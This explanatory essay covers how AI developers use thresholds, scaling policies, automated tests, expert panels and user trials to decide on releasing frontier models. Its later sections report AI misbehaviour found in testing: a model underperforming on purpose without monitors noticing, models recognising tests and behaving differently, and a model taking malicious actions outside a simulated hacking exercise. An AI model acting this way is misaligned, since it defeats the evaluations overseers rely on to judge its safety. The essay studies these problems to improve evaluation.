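# Weighting expert judgment, user testing and automated evaluations in AI release decisions

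## The release decision and the evidence behind it

Before an AI developer releases a new model to the public, it has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release, and on what terms. This question is most pressing for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because a model that can help a student with chemistry homework may also be able to help someone make a chemical weapon. The developer usually makes the decision itself, using evidence it has mostly gathered on its own.

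A developer has four broad options: to release the model as it stands, to release it with safeguards, to restrict it to vetted customers or its own staff, or to hold it back. Safeguards include classifiers, which are separate models that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chose to hold back in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which counts a developer's willingness to hold a model back among the things that determine whether people lose control of it.

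Developers usually make the release decision more than once. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe a loop in which the developer assesses the risk, adds safeguards if the risk is too high, and assesses again, until the risk is acceptable or the developer gives up on the release. Sometimes the developer has to withdraw a model already on the market. They also point out that the most advanced systems often go into use inside the company first, and that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases.

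### What it means to cross a threshold

A risk threshold is a level of expected harm (probability combined with severity) above which a developer may not release a model without further measures. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples of older industries that put numbers on such thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. At that limit, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have such a failure about once in twenty years. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable" and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Operators must reduce risks between those two levels as far as is reasonably practicable.

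AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it, such as the ability to give significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a biological weapon. Developers use the ability as a proxy for the risk, partly because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate an aviation-style probability, and partly because the risk depends on many things outside the model, such as how many people want to do harm and what other tools they have. Developers can at least test for an ability before release.

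The drawback of this substitution is that two models with the same ability can carry very different risks if one sits behind good safeguards and anyone can download and alter the other. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds tend to neglect this context, and that developers then struggle to justify why a given ability calls for a given safeguard.

The consequences of crossing a threshold also vary. By their account, Meta's thresholds trigger decisions such as "do not release" or "stop development", while each of Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds requires a set of safeguards. Under the second approach, a model can be well over a capability threshold and still be fit for release, provided the safeguards hold. Someone must still decide how much risk is tolerable. In AI this has mostly been the developer, whereas in aviation it is the Federal Aviation Administration.

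### Three kinds of evidence

An automated evaluation is a fixed set of tasks that a developer runs on a model, with software or another model scoring the results. One example is a set of multiple-choice questions about virology, scored by the number of right answers. In an explainer on safety testing, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mentions two question sets that cover biology and chemistry, GPQA (a few hundred questions) and WMDP (a few thousand). No one has to supervise the model while it answers, so a developer can repeat the test on every new version.

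Preparing such tests takes longer than running them. Much of the preparation is capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic first committed to a full round of testing every three months, then moved to six because its teams were rushed. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that some early evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A low score on such a test may understate the model's ability.

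A user trial tests a model on ordinary users before or during release. In an A/B test, the developer gives some users the new model and others the old one, then compares how the two groups rate the answers and how many users return. Other forms are the opt-in alpha, for volunteers, and the staged rollout, in which the developer opens the model to a growing share of its customers. A trial can involve hundreds to millions of people, and the first results may arrive within days. It measures how people use a model and whether they like it, but it probably reveals little about dangerous misuse, such as building a weapon, because few users will attempt it.

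An expert panel is a small group with relevant knowledge who test a model or estimate its risk. Three or four biologists might try to persuade a model to bypass its safeguards, then judge whether its answers would have helped someone make a weapon. Experts can notice things that scoring scripts don't look for, but they take time. Anthropic asks the outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days, though reviews can take longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, and the review dealt with models as they stood on 15 July.

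Some studies fall between these kinds. In an uplift study, researchers give one group of recruited people access to a model and another group none, and compare how well they do at a task such as planning an attack on paper. In a January 2024 RAND study cited by CSET, participants' own expertise was more likely than access to a model to affect the quality of their plans. In a bug bounty, a developer pays many skilled outsiders to find ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's bounties had hundreds of participants. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method, probably a heavily automated one, that would find at least as much as all those participants together. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September, and declared the goal met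 in October.

All of this evidence is indirect. As CSET notes, nobody tests for biological risk by carrying out an attack. A high score on virology questions suggests that a model can write a sound laboratory protocol, which suggests that it could help a malicious user, which suggests a higher chance of harm. Each step is an inference, and an automated test provides evidence only for the first.

### How a responsible scaling policy works

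A responsible scaling policy is a developer's published set of rules linking what its models can do to the safeguards they need. The term comes from the policy Anthropic issued in September 2023. Anthropic defined levels of capability and, for each, the safeguards that would keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable, which it called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The tests that triggered these requirements were fixed in advance and had a safety margin, so that Anthropic could act before the risk became unacceptable. It wanted a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from the threshold.

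Version 2.0, released in October 2024, dropped the preset tests. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that such tests "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". It would instead make an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Ruling out a threshold means showing that a model is below it, which requires more than failing to show that it is above. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold margin in this revision because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large the gap should be.

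Thresholds then became harder to rule out as the models improved. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. At the same time, it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

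Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, came two weeks later. Its main question was how much risk Anthropic's models posed overall, given their abilities and safeguards, rather than which side of each line a model fell on. Anthropic now answers that question in Risk Reports, published every three to six months. For each threat, a report sets out the risk that remains after safeguards, whether Anthropic believes its models have crossed the relevant threshold, and whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August breaks the case on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) into eight claims, among them that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to contain the harm if it exists. Not every release comes with a Risk Report, but when Anthropic publicly releases a model that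 is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

The rewrite also loosened the promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. It therefore separated what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and firmly committed to delay only in a few situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, expected some readers to be upset at the loss of "hard commitments", and replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. That is true, but outsiders could once ask whether a model had passed a named test, and now they have to judge the quality of an argument. Anthropic concedes that people may differ greatly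 on what counts as good risk assessment.

Four smaller revisions followed between April and July 2026, and three of them reworded a threshold. Version 3.4, which has four thresholds, took effect on 8 July and was still the newest version on the list that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December.

| Capability threshold | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
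| Models significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as its present ASL-3 set: classifiers, access controls, bug bounties, security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Models can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those safeguards to more uses; advise policymakers on the most worrying routes | The same argument, covering well-funded groups too |
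| Models with wide access and some autonomy could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that the models will not do so |
| Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automation has doubled the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work; ambitious security research; outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves |

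In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the last threshold, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

### Two kinds of mistake

A developer can err by releasing a model that exceeds the risk threshold or by holding back one that doesn't. The first mistake may cause irreversible harm. The second deprives people of any benefits the model would have brought and, by Anthropic's argument, may also let a less careful competitor take the lead. A stricter threshold makes the first mistake rarer but the second more common, so only better evidence can reduce both.

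How strict a developer should be depends on how large a loss each mistake would cause. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, L the loss from releasing it if it is, and C the loss from holding it back if it is not. The expected loss is p × L from releasing and (1 − p) × C from holding, so releasing is better only when p is below C / (C + L). If L is 99 times as large as C, the developer should hold the model back unless it is more than 99% sure that the model is under the threshold.

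Safeguards add a middle course. Suppose that C is 1 and L is 99, and that a set of safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm but make the model less useful, at a cost of 0.2 whether or not it is dangerous. These are the expected losses:

| Chance that the model is over the threshold | Release as it stands | Release with safeguards | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 4.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
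| 20% | 19.80 | 2.18 | 0.80 |

With these costs, plain release is best below about 0.2%, release with safeguards is best from there to about 7%, and holding the release is best above that. Real costs are much harder to obtain. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly under deep uncertainty and for harms that nobody can quantify, so the table illustrates only the general structure of the choice.

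Even if a developer knew exactly how bad each outcome would be, it would still need to estimate the probability of harm, and expert judgment, user testing and automated evaluations often support different estimates. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o did well in automated tests and with trial users, but some expert testers had misgivings. Experts also disagree with each other. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open problem how to combine evaluations, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies into one estimate.

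Developers' policies rarely specify how to weigh different kinds of evidence. Anthropic commits to publishing its evaluation results and the other evidence it considered, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, but it does not rank the kinds of evidence. Suppose automated tests indicate a 0.1% chance that a model is over the threshold, and a panel of experts estimates 20%. Given the costs above, the first figure supports immediate release and the second supports holding the model back, and the policy has no rule for choosing between them.

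## Setting the threshold: how much risk, and in what words

People can agree on the chance that a model is over a threshold and still disagree about releasing it. Suppose two people both put that chance at 2%. Each would release the model only if the chance is below C / (C + L), where C is the harm from a wrong delay and L is the harm from a wrong release. One believes a wrong release would be 9 times as bad as a wrong delay, so their limit is 10% and they would release. The other believes it would be 99 times as bad, so their limit is 1% and they would not. More testing might change the 2% estimate, but it can't settle their disagreement about how much worse a wrong release would be.

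Setting a threshold takes two kinds of judgment. The likelihood and severity of a harm are matters of fact, even when nobody knows them, and experts are better placed to estimate them. How much risk to accept is a matter of values. A virologist may be the best person to estimate the chance of an epidemic, but has no special authority on whether faster medical research is worth that chance. The people who might catch the disease have at least as much standing to judge that. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists some of the value judgments: how much weight to give a human life, future generations and the environment, and how cautious to be when estimates are very uncertain.

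Experts can mix facts and values without noticing. A biologist who thinks the chance of harm is 1% may report 5% to be on the safe side. A developer who then adds a safety margin counts the same caution twice. It is better to ask experts for their best estimate and build the caution into the threshold, where others can see and dispute it.

### Who decides how much risk to accept

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) calls the choice of how much risk to accept "an important political question", though for now developers mostly answer it themselves. The main argument for involving the public is that a company keeps the revenue from its model while other people bear much of the risk. Someone killed in an attack planned with a chatbot may never have used one. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to define acceptable risk,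 and better incentives. They also cite the US nuclear regulator's 1983 consultation on its safety goals as a precedent for asking the public.

Most experts seem to agree that companies should not set the threshold alone. The best evidence for this is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in August 2025. Of the 379 experts invited, 268 belonged to a network that advises the OECD and 111 were other AI researchers. In September and October 2024, 166 of them took part, rating up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A parallel public consultation asked six open questions and drew responses from 45 people.

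| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| The people most affected by the risks should have input | 1.04 |
| The general public should have input | 0.66 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

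The experts also agreed that different harms need different thresholds (1.22). Their answers varied most on whether to define some thresholds by the computing power used to train a model, and many were unsure how many levels of threshold there should be. Asked whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically be withheld, respondents averaged exactly zero, mainly because they distrusted current risk estimates. The survey was about how thresholds should work and did not settle what level of risk is acceptable.

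Some participants objected that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. This is a good reason not to ask the public whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but a weaker reason not to ask them how much risk is worth taking, because experts can explain the facts first. Very small probabilities, however, are hard for anyone to grasp.

Answers may also depend on how the question is worded. A risk of death of one in a million per person per year sounds negligible, but across the world's population it means about 8,000 deaths a year. People might well accept the risk under the first description and reject it under the second. Wording can influence experts too. Schuett and colleagues warn that their questionnaire may have suggested that thresholds are desirable, since it never asked whether they were. An organiser can word the question in several ways and publish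 all the results. If the answers vary widely, the public probably has no settled view for a regulator to use.

The hardest objection is that respondents may not represent everyone a model could harm. The 45 people in the consultation had mostly heard of it through a blog, email or LinkedIn, so they can't represent the public. A random sample would be better, but a model released in California can cause harm in Kenya, and a sample of Americans has no mandate to decide for Kenyans. I know of no sampling method that fully solves this, though a few executives at one company are even less representative.

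Regulators can look at the risks people already take, such as driving, instead of asking what risks they would accept. The experts were neutral on this method (−0.02). Drivers choose their risk and gain from it, unlike the victims of an engineered epidemic.

### From a level of risk to an ability

Koessler and colleagues propose that developers use risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds they use in practice. A company should first define a risk threshold, such as a limit on how much a system may raise the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. It should then work out which abilities would push the risk past that limit, set its capability thresholds with these in mind, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding on a release.

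The middle step needs a model of how an ability leads to harm. Suppose that one group per decade makes a serious attempt to kill 1,000 people with a biological weapon, and that each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The existing risk is then 1 in 10,000 per year. If society will accept at most another 1 in 10,000 per year, the capability threshold for an AI model becomes "doubles a group's chance of success". If the AI model also led more groups to try, a smaller increase in each group's chance of success would reach the limit.

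Koessler and colleagues argue that starting from risk lets a company treat biological and cyber threats consistently, because both can be measured in deaths or dollars. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder to declare an estimate acceptable after seeing it. But the estimates are poor, partly because companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might misuse them. A firm limit would also give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without dictating them, at least until the estimates improve. A company that exceeded one might have to notify its board or run more tests.

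Companies have only partly adopted this approach. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that they mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely the harm was. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) still described the companies' thresholds as ad hoc and poorly justified. Google DeepMind's thresholds refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but give no number. Anthropic judges overall risk in its Risk Reports, but mostly in phrases like "very unlikely". Industry may also be less keen on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds. In the Oxford survey, private-sector respondents were about neutral on the idea (−0.08), while the others favoured it (0.70).

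Anterola and colleagues tried the calculation for cyberattacks. They estimated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) could add $67.9 billion a year in damage. To keep the damage below their benchmark of $1 billion, which comes from California's legal definition of a catastrophe, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 divided by 67.9). Nearly every input is their own assumption, and they left out any benefit to defenders, so the 1.5% is not a sound basis for a release decision. The exercise is more useful as a list of what a developer would have to measure, such as how often banned customers get back in.

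### What other industries tolerate

Regulators elsewhere have set numerical limits on the risk of events that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an event with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

| Rule | Yearly chance of an event with 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances: unacceptable | 1 in 10,000 |
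| UK, transport of dangerous substances: acceptable | 1 in a million |
| Dutch nuclear industry: limit | 1 in a billion |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels: unacceptable | 1 in a billion |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels: acceptable | 1 in 100 billion |

Under the Dutch rule, the allowed probability of an accident falls faster than its death toll rises. The limit is 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths, and 10,000 times lower for one with 100 times as many. The regulator thus treats one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total deaths.

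Most regulators seem to have copied their numbers from other industries or countries, and an AI regulator could do the same. In the biological weapon example, a model that doubled a group's chance of success added a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, which is the British threshold for unacceptable risk. The British threshold for acceptable risk is 1 in a million, which would allow the model to raise the chance of success only from 0.100% to 0.101%. No trial with human volunteers could detect so small a change, so a developer that adopted this limit could not confirm by experiment that a capable model met it and would have to rely on calculation and on its safeguards.

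Experts moderately supported borrowing thresholds from other industries (0.61), but they agreed slightly more strongly that such thresholds may not suit AI (0.82). One difficulty is that the right tolerance for risk depends on the benefits. Shipping regulators took aviation's ratio of risk to benefit, with benefit measured by company revenue, and applied it to ships. Revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute, such as basic scientific discoveries. Koessler and colleagues suspect that AI will need its own cost-benefit analysis, although that is hard to do.

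A borrowed number also means little until someone defines what it covers. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, roughly their sum. The same problem arises across AI companies, because if ten developers are each allowed to add a risk of one in a million, the public bears a risk of ten in a million. The period also matters, since a limit on harm within 12 months would miss a weapon that takes three years to build. The baseline matters as well, because a developer that counts its rivals' reckless releases as part of the existing risk can use them to excuse its own.

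### One threshold, two readings

Agreeing on a level of risk is of little use if people interpret the threshold differently. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic described its AI research threshold as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean either that AI systems' overall capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April 2026.

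Two reviewers could agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold if they used different readings of it. Suppose that half of AI progress comes from researchers' work and half from growth in computing power. If a model doubles researchers' output and computing power grows as before, progress speeds up by only 50%. The model has crossed the threshold on the productivity reading but is well short of it on the progress reading. When METR questioned Anthropic's judgment on AI research later that year, both sides at least had a clearer definition to work from.

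The chemical and biological thresholds caused more trouble. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company conceded that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passed the lower threshold, for known weapons. The upper threshold, for new weapons, covered models that "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic wrote that "many models already" gave such help if the wording was taken at face value, but it concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold because a literal reading did not match the danger it had in mind. A critic who read the wording literally would have disagreed with that conclusion even while accepting all the facts about the model.

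Anthropic said it would probably change the wording, and did so in May. The threshold for new weapons now covers models that can replace scarce human specialists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this leaves out other ways a model could help. The change removed one ambiguity, but it also narrowed the threshold after models had met its literal terms. Anthropic may have been right that the old wording was poor, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a developer is correcting a threshold or weakening it for convenience unless the developer settles the wording before it sees the results.

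### Turning a vague threshold into a question

A threshold is easier to apply when it takes the form of a question with an answer that everyone would recognise. Take Anthropic's lower threshold: whether a model can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons. One possible version for biological weapons, with invented numbers, looks like this:

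| Part of the question | Precise version |
|---|---|
| Event | Plans by teams with the model score on average at least twice as high as plans by teams with only internet search |
| Date | The trial ends by 1 March 2027 and uses the version proposed for release |
| Conditions | 40 teams per group, all with undergraduate science degrees; safeguards off; fixed time and computing budget; graders who don't know which teams had the model |
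| Safety margin | The developer adds safeguards unless the trial rules out a ratio of 1.7 |

The margin between 1.7 and 2 allows for progress between tests. If the developer tests every six months and expects the ratio to rise by up to 0.3 in that time, it must act at 1.7 to avoid passing 2 unnoticed. Requiring the trial to rule out 1.7 also allows for measurement error. Suppose the trial gives a ratio of 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 1.9. The developer adds safeguards because the interval includes 1.7, even though the estimate is lower. With an interval of 1.3 to 1.6, it would not need to.

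By contrast, a developer that acted only once a trial had proved a ratio above 2 would do nothing about a measured ratio of 2.4 with an interval of 1.8 to 3.2. The choice between these rules is a value judgment about which mistake is worse. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin where the harm is graver and harder to reverse.

For its own trials with experts, which scored written laboratory protocols, Anthropic set a threshold ratio of 2 in advance. According to Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.97. The samples were small and no confidence intervals were published, so readers can't tell whether the true ratio for Opus 4.5 was below 2. Under the rule in the table, both models would have required safeguards.

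Experts can also estimate the answer to a precise question before the trial starts. If one says 10% and another 60%, they disagree about the model, and the trial will show who was closer. But a twofold improvement in written plans does not mean twice as many successful attacks, because growing and spreading a pathogen takes practical skill that can't be measured from a plan. Companies may also learn to do well on the measure without reducing the risk, which worried the surveyed experts too (1.20). It makes sense to keep the broad description as a statement of purpose and to revise the precise question when it stops serving that purpose, as long as the revision is made before the next results come in.

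### Comparing thresholds across developers

Differences in wording also make it hard to compare companies. The table follows the July 2026 comparison by Anterola and colleagues.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Help to groups with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 |
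| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm | Automates entire attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or the discovery of useful vulnerabilities |
| AI research | Doubles the pace of AI progress | Substantially accelerates AI progress | Multiplies the pace of AI progress by five for several months |

In April 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies treated two models capable of cyberattacks differently. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as over its cyber threshold and added safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview completed the attack more often but triggered no requirements under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold.

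Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds, which any company could make stricter. For cyberattacks, a model would cross the lowest threshold if it could complete the simulated attack even once within a fixed computing budget and a preset number of attempts. They attach a confidence interval to the result because ten attempts give only a rough estimate. If 2 succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

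They could not propose a minimum for biological weapons. No existing test covers every step of an attack, still separates strong models from weak ones, and has been independently confirmed. There have also been almost no sophisticated attacks in modern times to check an estimate against. The companies' wording for known weapons is fairly similar, but it is too vague for an auditor to measure anything against.

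For AI research, the proposed minimum is progress at five times the usual pace for at least three months. This reconciles two of the companies' thresholds, because five times the pace for three months and twice the pace for a year both yield 12 months more progress than usual (15 months' worth in three months and 24 months' worth in 12). However, a model must be more capable to produce the same gain in a quarter of the time, so the common minimum is laxer than Anthropic's threshold of twice the pace for a year. It also has no safety margin, because an auditor could confirm that a model had crossed it only after the three months of acceleration had happened.

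## What automated tests and user trials can show

Once a developer has written a threshold, it has to determine whether a model is above or below it. Automated tests cover only the problems that someone thought to test for. User trials can reveal unexpected behavior, but they mostly measure whether people like the model.

### What a score supports

If a model answers 80 of 100 virology questions correctly, its true success rate on similar questions is probably between 71% and 87%. Any conclusion about the chance of an attack requires a further inference from that score.

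High scores are more conclusive than low ones, because a model that fails may just have lacked the right prompt, tools or time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a report on the model's pre-release tests, therefore describes the results as "a lower bound for potential capabilities". The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, so a developer that allows only one attempt will underestimate what an attacker could get by trying repeatedly.

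The right test conditions depend on the question. For the ChatGPT models OpenAI released in August 2026, its *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports safety results at the lowest reasoning setting, where the model reasons least before answering, because most people use it that way. It reports results for dangerous abilities at the highest setting. Even a thorough test can fail if the model underperforms on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, when instructed to do this, could do so without the company's monitors noticing.

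Comparisons with human experts also need care. GPT-5.5 Instant beat the median expert, who scored 22.1%, on 350 virology problems, but fell short of the experts' consensus score of 54% on a second test, which asked models to fix faulty laboratory protocols. Both tests covered laboratory troubleshooting, but the first compared the model with a typical individual and the second with the combined judgment of a group. A developer that had run only one of them could have reported either that its model outperformed experts or that it did not.

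Saturation is a problem for every fixed test as models improve. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. When a model gets a perfect score on a test of dangerous ability, the developer at least knows it can't rule out that ability, but a perfect score on a safety test is harder to interpret because the model may be safe or the test may be too easy.

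OpenAI ran into this second problem with its standard test of whether models refuse forbidden requests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) said the test no longer gave a useful signal and introduced harder conversations that resembled real use. OpenAI later described these as cases its existing models had handled badly. They are therefore useful for comparing two models, but the error rates do not show how often either model would fail with ordinary customers.

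### When a test rewards the wrong thing

A test can also reward something other than the quality it is supposed to measure. HealthBench, a test of medical advice, scores each answer against a list of criteria. Longer answers have more chances to meet them, even if patients would find a shorter answer more useful. To correct for this, OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Among three of its models, the correction moves GPT-5.5 from first place to last:

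| Model | Average length in characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

The oldest model looks best on raw scores, but raw scores favor longer answers. A company that trained its models to raise the raw score would partly be training them to write more. Adjusting for length helps only because someone noticed the problem and could measure length. It is much harder to adjust a score for flattery or false confidence, which graders may mistake for quality.

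### Models that recognise a test

A good test result is less reassuring if the model knew it was being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, spent three days evaluating a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. In 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about whether the model was well aligned.

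Counting how often a model remarks unprompted that it is being tested can understate how often it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When the institute asked Claude Opus 4.6 afterwards whether it had been in a test, the model recognised 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who tracked only the unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was worse at recognising tests.

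It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In one experiment that the same paper reviews, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, doing so had little effect on the answers of several openly available models.

OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks that its staff had given to coding agents and replayed the last step of each with two models, using a simulator in place of the real tools. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, in 9.6% of cases against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it suspected a test, although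 the models may have had suspicions that they did not write down.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited using it. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the setting might be fake. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the setting was fake, the test exaggerates the danger. But other companies' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a developer can't dismiss the result.

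*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that developers should measure how a model's behaviour differs between test-like and realistic conditions, and limit their safety claims accordingly. Developers can create realistic conditions by letting real people use the model.

### What user trials measure

An A/B test assigns users to the old or new model at random, so if enough people take part, any clear difference between the groups must come from the model. The company compares a few simple measures:

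| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up rate | The share of rated answers that users liked | The opinions of everyone who did not click |
| Side-by-side preference | Which of two answers a user picks | How much better it was, and why |
| Return rate | How many users come back the next day or week | Whether coming back was good for them |

With 10,000 side-by-side comparisons, a company can estimate how often users prefer one model to another to within about one percentage point. But these comparisons measure only what users preferred at the time. Someone who is told that their plan to quit a job is brilliant may give the answer a thumbs-up that evening and regret quitting a year later.

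An opt-in alpha gives the company fuller comments, because the volunteers expect to give feedback. But the volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, and may not include the people a model is most likely to harm. A staged rollout limits the damage from a problem, since the company can stop at 1% or 10% of users. That works only if the problem appears in the data before the next stage begins. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may take weeks to develop, so a rollout that lasts a day or two will not reveal it.

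### Why trials miss rare harm

If a company reviews n conversations and finds no harm, the true rate of harm may still be above zero. To find how high it could plausibly be, suppose each conversation independently has a probability p of causing harm. The chance of seeing no harm in n conversations is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

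| Conversations reviewed, with no harm found | Highest plausible rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

Ruling out a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations takes about 30,000 conversations if reviewers recognise the harm every time, and about 300,000 if they recognise only one case in ten. The conversations must also resemble ordinary use and be independent of each other. Thirty thousand conversations with the same 300 people provide much less information, because those people may not include anyone who is vulnerable.

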